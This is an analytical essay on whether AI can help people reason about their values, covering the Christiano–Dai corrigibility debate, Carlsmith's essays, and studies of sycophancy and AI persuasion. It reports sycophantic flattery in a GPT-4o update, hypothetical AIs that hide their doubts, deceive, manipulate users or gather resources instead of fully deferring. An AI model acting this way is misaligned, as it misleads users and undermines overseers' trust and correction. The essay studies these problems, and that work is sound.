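Christiano chose the current user, and agreed that the AI, the user or anything else could influence that user's values. He wanted the AI to change them in the way the user wanted, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way. They might still be worse off if the AI was better at some kinds of thinking than at others, but he thought separate work should deal with that. He also said he did not require an AI that eliminated moral error. Someone who must answer a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without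 help, and an AI that understood this could be careful about irreversible commitments and value drift.

Dai replied that he wanted an AI as competent at morality and philosophy as at science and persuasion, and ideally more so, to leave a margin of safety. He had never asked for an infallible one. He worried that small errors in its understanding of how the user wanted to change could compound into a large drift in values. Worse, the user might have only a vague idea of the change they wanted. The outcome would then depend largely on the AI's default behavior, and might be far from where the user's own reflection would have led.

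He suggested that they could at least agree on a list of problems that corrigibility does not solve: protecting people from value drift caused by AI, deciding what an AI should do when its user has no clear idea of how to change, and making AI competent to help with moral questions. Christiano agreed that these were separate problems and worth listing, but thought them significantly less important than corrigibility. Outside alignment, he was more worried that AI would give people access to destructive technologies, or to further AI that existing alignment methods did not cover. He saw philosophical competence as part of a broader problem, that AI may be better at tasks with rapid feedback.

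Christiano also doubted that AI was an unusual threat to people's values. Dai expected AI to eventually mediate most human interaction, and so to affect people far more than any earlier change in communications. Christiano accepted that AI would have a larger effect than earlier changes, but argued that an aligned AI would at least be trying to limit the disruption. He found it plausible that compulsory schooling, changes in work, weaker family ties and declining religion had done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they would not endorse.

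Dai got most of what he asked for on the narrower question of help with values. One can accept Christiano's ranking of the dangers and still conclude that wanting to help does not make an AI good at it. Dai's example does not show that a real AI would be more biased than a human adviser, who will also have favourite kinds of argument. But millions of people may consult the same model and hear only its bias, rather than the several they would hear from different friends.

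### Leaving the problem to AI

Perhaps people could build corrigible AI first and let it help with metaphilosophy afterwards. Dai had listed this as one way things might go right. AIs would be corrigible to their users, some of whom would care about philosophy, and would keep those users safe until somebody solved the philosophical problems. Dai's other options were to solve the problems before building advanced AI, to solve metaphilosophy and program it in, to have AI learn philosophical reasoning from people, or to halt technological progress for thousands or millions of years of reflection. Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for a newsletter, was most optimistic that corrigible AI would "just work".

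Shah reasoned that people who oversee an AI and care about philosophy will also think about value drift, and that a corrigible AI will take care not to corrupt their values if they make this concern clear. He thought many of Dai's worries had little to do with AI in particular. If a question from an AI would corrupt someone's values, it would presumably do the same if they thought of it alone. With an AI's help, people could work out a theory of how values become corrupted, and the AI could hold back its risky questions until the theory was ready.

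Dai answered that competition would push companies to build AIs that obey their customers, so the customers would have to be cautious too. If the AIs obeyed the companies instead, that power might corrupt the companies. People can also want to be careful without knowing how. An AI that is unsure what its user wants may need to ask many questions, and any of them might change the user's values.

Shah's suggestion of waiting doesn't help a man making his will. His valet can't put off every question that might affect the man's values, because the valet has to ask "What do you mean by a good charity?", and that question might affect them.

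They disagreed mainly about whether an AI could help develop the theory. Dai argued that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't be much help. Shah responded that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, that will be true whether or not people start work now. He saw no argument for the other possible reading, that AI will be unable to help because people did not start early.

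Shah also questioned whether AI would be worse at philosophy than at technology, since philosophical text is plentiful and easy to obtain, while many technologies need slow experiments. He expected developers to produce AI in a way that resembled human development, which should give it a similar profile of abilities. He added that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement. Dai replied that scientific papers outnumber philosophical ones, and that scientists can use experiments to find their mistakes. He accepted that AI might develop philosophical ability for the same unknown reason that humans did. But he argued that people without a theory of good philosophy could not tell whether an AI that appeared to be helping was pushing them "off the rails".

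Shah agreed that relying on an ability nobody understands was a strong argument for Dai's position. He was still optimistic, but he had already removed his optimism from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it. He tried arguing that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than new technology had disrupted people's values. But he conceded that people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would not see it that way.

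The need for a check is the best reason in this exchange to start the research early. It also weakens another participant's argument for waiting, which was that a well-meaning AI that was bad at philosophy would try hard to improve and would keep its options open in the meantime. That may be true if the AI knows it is bad at philosophy, but in Dai's 2018 example neither the AI nor its user knows that the AI is biased.

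### The proposed research

Philosophy here means work on confusing problems that people have no explicitly understood method for solving. Metaphilosophy is the attempt to help by finding out what such problems have in common and how people make progress on them. Dai ultimately wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, just as decision theory is about how people ought to choose. Dai describes success as understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning.

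Researchers would naturally begin by describing how people reason when they do philosophy. They would then have to explain why this reasoning works, when it does. Developers could build the resulting theory into an AI, or use it to check whether an AI's arguments are good or merely persuasive. Dai hopes that many people would find such a theory convincing and so have a reason to trust an AI's philosophy. He admits that they might fail to recognise the right theory, but thinks there is at least a chance that it would look obviously correct.

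One person who discussed the subject with Dai suggested that people learn rules of thumb where experience can correct them, and that philosophy applies those rules where it can't. For example, gamblers learn to avoid any set of bets that is bound to lose money, and philosophers turned this into an argument about what makes beliefs rational. Similarly, Socrates suggested that virtue might be the same in men and women because health and strength are. If this theory is right, philosophy becomes less reliable the further it moves from the situations where people tested their rules.

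Dai found that this did not match his own experience of working on decision theory, and he thought it too coarse to explain detailed philosophical reasoning or to make an AI good at it. Even so, it gives some idea of what a useful result might look like. Suppose the valet argues that his employer should give to whichever cause could benefit the most people, including people who will not be born for a million years. "Help more people where you can" is a sensible rule for comparing two malaria programmes, and the valet could warn his employer that he is now applying it far beyond any case he has tried it on. The warning would let the employer see a weakness that neither the valet's honesty nor his own satisfaction would reveal, and would still leave the conclusion to him.

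Dai has also proposed a way to recover from mistakes, based on what idealised humans would conclude. If a user had picked up corrupted values, a sufficiently powerful AI might undo the damage later, perhaps by superhuman persuasion. This is an alarming way to help one person with their values, because the user would have to trust the AI's picture of their idealised self over their present objections. If that picture was wrong, the AI would corrupt the user's values while trying to repair them.

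The descriptive part of the programme might be the most useful for an assistant that helps people reflect on their values. Researchers could study how people change their minds about what matters to them, and which of those changes they are still glad of years later. This research would not require a theory of ideal reasoning, and its findings would be meaningful even to someone who thinks there are no moral facts.

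Very few people do this work. In his 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked why almost nobody else was interested, and described the positions of four people he knew. One expected to make digital copies of human minds and leave philosophy to them. Another thought that philosophical competence would not be very hard to ensure and had an unpublished idea for doing it, but was too busy to discuss it. A third kept metaphilosophy in mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it was important but was better suited to alignment work. The subject has since gained some attention. In 2026, the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai about whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

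### An estimate of the odds

In an online discussion between two AI safety writers, one put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at "maybe 30 or 40%", where "by default" meant without its developers trying hard to give it this competence in particular. The estimate assumed successful intent alignment, meaning that the AI is trying to do what people want. An AI counted as philosophically competent if it would not cause an existential catastrophe, roughly the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, through philosophical incompetence. Taken literally, the estimate implies a 60 to 70 percent chance that an intent-aligned superintelligence would cause such a catastrophe unless developers made a special effort to prevent it.

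The participant based this number mostly on Dai's writings, so it reflects how persuasive one reader found them and is not independent evidence. The participant also mentioned that OpenAI's o1, then the leading model, did much better in subjects with clear right answers. At that time, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 27 percent chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" five years after the arrival of AI with general human-level ability. The participant advised treating that figure with caution because the question was so unlike most others on the site.

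Neither number is easy to apply to help with personal values. An assistant could avoid causing any catastrophe and still nudge every user towards tidy principles. Another might be excellent at helping people with their wills but make a disastrous mistake about the distant future.

The other writer in the discussion drew a more useful distinction here, between *weak* and *strong* philosophical competence. An AI with weak competence reasons well about complex questions whose answers are empirical but can't be tested yet. Strong competence extends to questions that seem to have no empirical grounding, such as those about the nature of morality. The writer expected weak competence to arrive before strong superintelligence, because it would be useful for many tasks and developers could select for it. They could give an AI toy problems with known answers and see which training methods led to good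 reasoning.

One of the writer's examples of an empirical question was whether an AI would do something that its user, if better informed, would consider terrible. What a person would value after reflection looks like a similar question, which supports the default view. But the method needs problems with known answers, and these are scarce because nobody can reflect twice from the same starting point.

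### Whether the research is tractable

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who was building a company called the concept of metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad". They argued that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will end up at metaphilosophy, and that a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. They also thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that building a company would probably clear up more philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation. They said that acting in the world had already taught them more about their own values than reading could have.

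Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and for examples of people who had done it successfully. The commenter described personal experience and made a comparison to physicists, who need particle accelerators to study the fundamentals of nature, but did not name a philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way. One reason Dai gave for choosing metaphilosophy was that studying it seemed less likely to do harm than anything else he could work on in AI.

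The commenter's point is stronger for personal values than for philosophy. The billionaire could give a modest sum to each of two charities, visit both and see which gift he is happier with. A valet could suggest this without a theory of good reasoning. Experiments won't help with every choice, though, because some, such as what to leave in a will, take effect only after death.

The same commenter thought there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. Another participant argued, contrary to the commenter's intent, that if philosophy has no right method, people cannot leave it to AI to discover one. They therefore need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand over their thinking to something smarter. The billionaire faces a small version of this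 problem each time he lets his valet choose what to read to him.

The breadth of the research matters more because it may not produce results quickly. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take "at least multiple decades". Another critic feared that advocates would define a problem nobody could solve and then use it to justify costly policies such as a pause in AI development, and wanted a much narrower programme. Someone else objected that narrowing it too early would lead researchers back to the strategies they wanted an alternative to, and proposed that at least a few people keep working on it as a hedge.

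A field can also make good progress without solving its foundations. Shmi, a commenter with a background in physics, replied to Dai with the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Soviet physicists rejected the theory for years because of a mathematical inconsistency. Other physicists found ways to work around the inconsistency, and the theory became the most precise in physics even though the problem remained. Shmi suspected that AI alignment could make adequate progress in a similar way. But physicists knew their theory worked because its predictions matched their measurements, while a person persuaded by a bad moral argument has no such check.

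Carlsmith objects that people can take a good next step without knowing how the whole path ends. People have always revised their values without a theory of how to do it, and the billionaire can learn that a charity's programme failed without first deciding what makes reasoning good. Dai allows that humanity may get lucky and solve its philosophical problems well enough without much difficulty, though he would not rely on it. His worry about snowballing errors also applies to Carlsmith's objection, because each step changes the person who judges the next one. How much this matters depends on whether that person can undo earlier steps. A donor who gives every year can give differently if he notices that he no longer recognises his reasons for the last gift, but the billionaire cannot change his will once it takes effect.

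## The view that the ability will come but its use may not

Carlsmith's position is between the optimists' and Dai's. In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will probably be able to reason about values in the way people would want. He is less sure that developers will get them to do it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he wrote the essay on his own behalf and the company's communications staff did not review it.

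### What "human-like" means

Philosophers often take a familiar concept and ask how it applies to an unfamiliar case. For example, someone might define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider a man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. He has a justified true belief, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge, so either the definition or that judgment has to change. Carlsmith compares this to *out-of-distribution generalisation*, the machine learning term for how a system handles inputs unlike those it was trained on. People's intuitions cover a limited range of cases, and philosophy is one way to extend them. The billionaire knows what fairness to his grandnephews requires, but has never had to ask what he owes to strangers on another continent.

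Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants from AI "human-like" rather than "good" or "correct" because he doubts that there is always one right way to extend a concept, as in his example of the pigs. If the way people want concepts extended depends on accidents of human psychology, teaching it to an AI would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics, where any intelligent species might arrive at the same methods. He suspects that this also applies to some questions outside ethics, such as whether to keep using an old concept after science has changed our picture of the world.

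People also differ in how they reflect. Carlsmith treats "whose version of philosophy?" as the same kind of question as "aligned to whom?" and takes no strong stand on either. The question matters a lot for help with personal values, because an AI that reasons as people typically do might still not reason as the billionaire does. Text by millions of writers seems more likely to teach an AI the typical way of reasoning than his.

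### Why capability might come without the disposition

An AI that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at reasoning about values in a way people would endorse, because that is one of those tasks. It could know how people would extend their ethics to a moral dilemma. The traditional fear in AI safety is that it would know this and not care, much as a confidence trickster can understand his victim's values without caring about them.

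However, the argument's premise already assumes most of its conclusion. Dai worries about AI that surpasses people at science, programming and persuasion but not at philosophy, and the argument does not apply to such a system. Carlsmith says only that the capability will probably come "eventually". He accepts that people may want it sooner, and that this could take specialised data and a lot of tedious work. His position is therefore closer to Dai's than his optimism about capability first suggests.

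In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the previous essay in the same series, Carlsmith offers some support that does not depend on AI being better at everything. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they need some grasp of concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Evolution could not have aimed humans at spreading their genes in the same way, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. Carlsmith thinks this early understanding makes it more likely that human concepts will also shape what AI systems try to do. He adds that quite basic training methods have already produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations.

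Carlsmith therefore has some hope for the disposition too, but he thinks it is the harder part. Developers would have to *elicit* the reasoning, or get a system to use an ability it already has. They face this problem with any research that is hard to check by experiment or proof, such as an argument that a new AI system is safe to release. He gives two reasons why philosophy, and especially ethics, might be harder still.

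One possible reason that good ethical reasoning may be harder to elicit is that ethics may have no privileged method for training to find. Some ways of arguing about the safety of a new technology lead to better predictions than others, and alien species would plausibly converge on the better ones. An AI might pick up these methods from its other training, or recognise them as the obvious ones to use. If human ethical reasoning is only one of many possible ways to reason about ethics, an AI may not pick it up or recognise it in the same way. Carlsmith offers this as a possible explanation, and says it is not totally clear to him why it would make eliciting harder.

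The same worry applies to Carl Shulman's plan to find the best reasoning methods by testing them on questions with checkable answers. In Forethought's newsletter, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right ways to reason about checkable and uncheckable questions could differ, but thinks the plan gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. A method with a perfect record on checkable questions could still give the billionaire's old loyalties less weight than he would give them.

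Carlsmith's other reason is that ethics never produces empirical results. Researchers can't yet check a forecast for 2040, but they can grade the same forecaster on next month's events. They can also try out a type of safety argument on a system that could do little harm. Ethics has no comparable easy cases to test on. Researchers can observe that opinions changed or that a consensus formed, but not whether the consensus is right. Personal values are a little different, since a donor can say years later whether he regrets a gift. But the advice behind the gift may also have changed what he regrets.

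### Manipulation

Carlsmith does not think every philosophical mistake is a disaster. People disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether a remark was dishonest, and these disagreements do little harm. He also observes that the answer often matters less when it is less clear how a concept applies. His main example of a concept that AIs must get right is manipulation. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs ended up systematically manipulating humanity, and he believes people understand the concept poorly. Brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. Highly capable AIs will also be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers, so they will face cases that no human adviser has had to think about.

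An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating someone could ask what counts as manipulation. Carlsmith argues that this may fail if the situation is too complicated for a person to understand, if there is no time to ask, or if the AI foresees that the answer depends on how it puts the question. The last difficulty matters most for help with personal values, because it can arise in an ordinary conversation about a simple choice.

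Suppose the valet has two honest ways to teach the billionaire about charity. He can start with figures on what different programmes achieve, or with the people and places that have mattered in the billionaire's life. He foresees that the figures will lead to the malaria charity and the memories to the home-town hospital. To be fair, he decides to let the billionaire choose where to start. But the billionaire will choose the figures if asked, "Would you like to see the evidence before your feelings get involved?", and the memories if asked, "Would you like to start with what you already care about, before you look at other people's statistics?" The valet could ask him which question he would prefer, but he can foresee how the wording of that request would affect the answer too. A less perceptive valet would influence his employer just as much by accident, but this one knows the result of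 each wording, so he cannot avoid choosing between them.

The valet could toss a coin to avoid choosing the outcome himself, but then the fate of an estate would depend on chance. A better remedy is to show the billionaire both questions and tell him where each would probably lead. The valet would still have to choose an order and a wording, and the billionaire may react to being predicted. But if he gives the same answer whichever question he sees first, the order doesn't matter and his answer can stand. The valet has to rely on his own sense of what is fair only if the billionaire's answers keep changing with the presentation. Carlsmith wants AI systems to have a sense of fairness that people would endorse, and to act on it.

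Carlsmith argues that a rough approximation of human concepts is often enough, because he wants AI that follows instructions safely, not AI with values so perfect that people could let it run the world. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it sometimes makes mistakes that no human would make. Similarly, an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might behave honestly in all the cases that matter. He sets a stricter standard for manipulation, where subtle differences between concepts can change whether something counts as manipulative. He also thinks this problem cannot wait for better AI, since people will be talking to existing AI while they work on it. An assistant that helps people reflect on their values regularly faces these subtle cases, so rough concepts are less likely to be enough for it than for an assistant that writes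 software.

### Whether the capability is more than prediction

If no way of reasoning about values is privileged, the only standard left seems to be what people would endorse. Being good at human-like philosophy might then mean only being good at predicting human verdicts. Some of Carlsmith's wording invites this reading, such as his statement that superintelligences "will know what human-like philosophy is".

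But a machine that only predicted verdicts would be a poor helper. If it printed "malaria charity", and was always right about what the billionaire would conclude after a year of reflection, he still could not ask it why or find the step he disagreed with. To help him think, an assistant has to notice that two of his beliefs conflict, find a case that makes the conflict clear to him, and suggest a principle that he had not considered but recognises as his own once he hears it. An assistant can be better or worse at each of these even if there are no moral facts.

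A sufficiently detailed prediction would include all of these steps, but only for one course of reflection. Which course should count depends on the billionaire's own views about how he wants to think. The more such views he has, the more there is for an AI to be right about.

Eventually those views give no further guidance. Two assistants could know the same things about the billionaire, and one might begin with the figures while the other begins with his home town. Neither has made a mistake or missed a fact, so they differ only in disposition. This supports Carlsmith's claim that disposition is the main problem, but it also complicates his account. He mostly describes an AI that knows the human way of reasoning and may fail to use it. In these cases, the AI has nothing further to learn about the billionaire's way of reasoning. Developers can ask, at most, that the AI recognises this, tells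 him that the order is likely to affect the result, and does not habitually push every user in the same direction.

### Whether an AI can defer and still think freely

Developers also want assistants to respect their users' wishes and accept correction. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that training them to do this may damage their ability to reason about values.

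Dai starts from the fact that nobody has settled what values are. The arguments for every theory are flawed or inconclusive, so a competent reasoner should be unsure which is true. On some of these theories, serving human wishes could be wrong. If there are objective moral facts, an AI should presumably follow them when they conflict with what people want. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after reflection, an AI has its own real values and cannot be sure they match any human's. Dai concludes that a competent AI would not be fully committed to serving people. It would do what he thinks a wise human should do, which is to gather generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes and wait until someone has solved moral philosophy.

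Developers do not want an AI that behaves like this, so their training will tend to discourage the reasoning that leads to it. Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its behaviour, which he thinks is true now and will stay true for the foreseeable future. He suggests that the AI might adopt a strong form of moral anti-realism, because that view makes it easiest to be sure that serving people is not wrong. It might instead say that it is uncertain about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

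Each of these would affect the help people get. Suppose the billionaire believes there is a true answer to what he owes strangers. An assistant trained into anti-realism would tend to tell him that it depends on what he cares about, and he might stop looking for the answer. Nobody would have intended this, and the assistant would seem respectful and modest. An assistant that hid its doubts would be worse, because it would answer his questions about its reasoning dishonestly.

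Dai's post describes a mechanism but gives no experimental evidence that it operates. In a separate discussion, one participant said that people seem to make good progress brainstorming about philosophy with base models, which have had no assistant training, and that users of ordinary assistants complain that the assistants lack creativity. This fits Dai's suspicion, but it is a second-hand impression, and assistant training might reduce creativity for reasons unrelated to doubts about obedience.

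Developers have reasons to worry about where free reasoning leads. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begins to deceive people. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which could have a similar effect. According to these arguments, people should distrust many of their moral beliefs because evolution shaped those beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. The arguments would support drastic changes to human values, so Dale and Saad propose using them to test alignment methods. They think a system that abandons its values in response is probably vulnerable in other ways too.

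If the billionaire asks an assistant about such an argument, the assistant should be able to explain why some philosophers find it convincing, and it should still be honest with him afterwards. Training that made the assistant unable to take the argument seriously would preserve its good behaviour but make it less useful to him.

The most detailed reply to Dai came from a commenter on his post who shares some of his concern. The commenter imagines having grown up believing that slavery is natural and good. An AI trained only to echo that person's values could not help improve them, and the training might also make it think less clearly. But the commenter sees no conflict if the AI values, for its own sake, a relationship with its principal in which it stays open to correction. As it became more capable, it would get better at maintaining that relationship. Dai answered that a philosophically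 competent AI would doubt this value too.

In response, the commenter distinguished between what an agent wants now and what it believes about its values. Someone might pay a dollar to become more easy-going and, once changed, no longer be willing to pay a dollar for that change. The earlier wish was unstable, but the person was not mistaken about having it. Similarly, an AI could firmly want to remain correctable while being very unsure what is good, what its principal wants, or even whether it would keep this wish on reflection. The commenter thinks this wish is safer to hold firmly than most, because an AI that accepts correction does not lock anyone into bad values.

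People do something like this. A valet might wonder whether anyone should spend his life serving a rich man, and still serve his employer faithfully. Dai could reasonably reply that people are inconsistent, and that a more consistent reasoner would eventually act on its doubts. Whether an AI would do so depends on how training connects its beliefs to its actions, and neither of them had evidence about that.

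For most help with personal values, the conflict is probably less severe than Dai's general argument suggests. The billionaire needs his valet to think freely about charity, and few conclusions about charity would give the valet a reason to stop serving him. An AI's reasoning would be under more pressure if a user asked about obedience, loyalty or the moral status of AI, so an assistant could be a poor guide to those questions even if it helped well with most others.

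Deference also leaves much of the skill unexplained. The commenter says that the person should endorse their moral progress at the end, and that it should also be "a faithful and natural reflection of the starting point". A man raised to approve of slavery might come to oppose it in this way, but an AI that defers to his present opinion will not help him do so. In the discussion of *Corrigibility scales to value alignment*, one side claimed that a corrigible AI will increasingly learn to understand what its principal wants. A critic replied that this is true if corrigibility is defined to include such learning, but that developers must then solve the problem of learning someone's values before they can be confident that their AI is corrigible. Christiano's argument from helpfulness also leaves that problem unsolved.

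A deferential AI also needs guidance on how far it may change someone. One participant in a related discussion described a man who, on Monday, wants to want to exercise on Tuesday, but is wary of tampering with himself. A corrigible AI could make this change if instructed to, but the participant doubted that making it unasked would count as corrigible. The billionaire's request that his valet teach him is a kind of instruction, but it gives the valet very little idea of how much he is willing to change.

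### Carlsmith's proposed measures

Carlsmith thinks that researchers can make real progress on eliciting human-like philosophy now, mostly with tools they already use for other work that is hard to check. He recommends:

- collecting excellent human examples for training, especially of people extending a principle to a new case in the middle of a real decision
- training related abilities, such as logic, legal analysis, forecasting and sensitivity to language
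- using the best human judges, who may recognise good reasoning that they could not have produced
- developing *scalable oversight*, or methods that let people supervise work too difficult for them to judge unaided
- giving AI systems the chance to reflect on their own values in a contained setting, and studying what happens
- using transparency tools to examine how a system reached a conclusion
- getting help from AI with all of this

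The preference for real decisions makes sense for personal values, because a record of someone choosing between two charities shows hesitations and changes of mind that a journal article usually leaves out. Researchers could also use the experiments with reflection to test part of Dai's argument, by comparing how a model reasons about ethics before and after it is trained to defer. But the examples and the human judging work only if people can tell whether a conversation helped someone think or merely left them pleased with the result.

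## Whether there is a usable training signal

Dai doubts that developers can reliably reward good help with values. People who expect models to learn this skill by default think ordinary training rewards it enough, or that it will develop alongside abilities that are easier to score. Developers score a model's outputs in several ways, and these reward quite different things when someone asks for help with a question of value.

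### What each kind of training rewards

Imagine that the billionaire takes his question about charities to an AI assistant.

Developers begin by training a model to imitate text, first by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of writing, and then by fine-tuning on example conversations with replies written by people or earlier models. The model scores well when its output matches the text. If the writers of the examples usually asked donors what they already supported before suggesting anything, or always began with cost figures, the model will learn to do the same. Few texts record whether the person was glad of the advice years later, so imitation rewards typical advice, whether good or bad.

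In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and developers score them with what OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls *reward signals*. The scores often come from paid raters who compare two replies, or from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The billionaire's rating would reflect whether a reply was clear, polite and relevant, but it would contain almost no information about which charities the assistant left out, or what he would have concluded if the assistant had started the conversation differently.

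A program can score verifiable tasks. In the billionaire's case, it could catch a wrong figure for the cost of a malaria programme, or a false claim about what a principle implies, but it could not score the assistant's choice of which figures to mention. Training on checkable answers improves the rest of the skill only if the ability it builds carries over.

A developer can also write a list of criteria for a good reply, called a *rubric*, and have a model grade replies against it. The criteria might include whether the assistant found out what the billionaire already cares about, whether it admitted that his values might leave the choice open, and whether it gave similar attention to effectiveness and to personal ties. The last criterion would lower the grade of the honest valet who spends an hour on statistics and two minutes on the home-town hospital. A rubric can therefore reward parts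 of the skill that users overlook, but only as far as its author understands good help and its grader can recognise it.

Finally, a model can grade its own work. It writes several replies and compares them, and training then makes the kind it prefers more likely. This needs no human raters, but it adds no information about the billionaire and can only reinforce preferences the model already has.

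| Training score | Parts of the skill it can reward | Parts it rewards poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Drawing out views and laying out options about as well as the writers did; predicting how people typically change their minds | Presenting without steering, since the text contains the writers' own slants |
| Human ratings | Perceptive questions; clear and relevant options | Avoiding a slant that the rater did not notice; saying that the answer is open when the rater wanted a verdict |
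| Checkable answers | Facts and implications; forecasts of choices that people later make | Drawing out views; deciding what to include and in what order |
| Rubric graded by a model | Any part for which someone can write a criterion and a grader can apply it | Whatever the criteria omit or the grader misses |
| A model's grading of its own arguments | Laying out arguments and their implications | Anything that depends on the particular user |

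### When approval rewards the wrong thing

OpenAI trains its models with many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights it gives them shape the resulting model, and it got the balance wrong in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

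OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, on 2 May, named several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may also have contributed, so the ratings may not be the only cause. The explanation gives the default view some support, since OpenAI already had a signal that worked against flattery until other signals diluted it.

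User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the update. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and it did well on the automated tests, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' unease suggests that experienced people can notice problems that don't show up in ratings, although several of them had been more worried about tone and style than about flattery.

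OpenAI saw that something was wrong within a weekend of making the update public. This fits the optimists' claim that people notice incompetence, at least when the failure is this crude.

Experiments on sycophantic advice show why subtler failures might last longer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, so the rate may not hold for current models.

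Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect the people who receive them. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. One also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether the researchers said the reply came from a human or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

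| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

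A developer who tracks only ratings and return visits sees only the last two columns. The approving model does better on those measures, and the developer would not see that its users had become surer of themselves and less willing to apologise.

The live chat is the closest of the three to help with personal values. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they chose ambiguous types of conflict. They told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Since both versions had a slant, the difference between the groups measures how far an adviser can steer people, regardless of who was right. Participants called the two versions objective, fair or free from bias about equally often. If they could not detect a slant this crude, they would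 probably not detect an adviser's sincere preference for statistics.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. They show only that people prefer an adviser who approves of them to one who condemns them. It is still unclear whether people also prefer flattery to patient, well-chosen questions. If they don't, ordinary ratings could reward real help more often than these results suggest.

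### Persuasion is easier to score

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political, so within a quarter of an hour they had a numerical measure of each persuader's success.

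Across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

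The researchers used general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, so the study does not show that training on persuasion scores produced the ability. Measurement did help them choose the prompt, which told the AI to supply information because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective. But a clear score does not guarantee quick improvement. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had shifted opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. They gained only one point, which could have been chance.

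The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write and how fast. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This makes it hard to reward good help with values, because a good helper also supplies relevant information quickly. An assistant that gives the billionaire 300 words of true and relevant facts in every reply might be teaching him or persuading him, and he would probably rate it highly either way. A fundraiser can use donation counts to train for persuasion, but there is no equally simple measure of whether an assistant informs people without steering them.

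### Rewarding good arguments

Developers could reward the quality of an assistant's arguments instead of what users like. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with one of the company's small Gemma 4 models. They hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

The study used moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A logic program confirmed that in each case someone could fulfil either of two duties but not both, which left 156 dilemmas. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers arguing from each of five ethical standpoints, including Kantian and utilitarian ethics.

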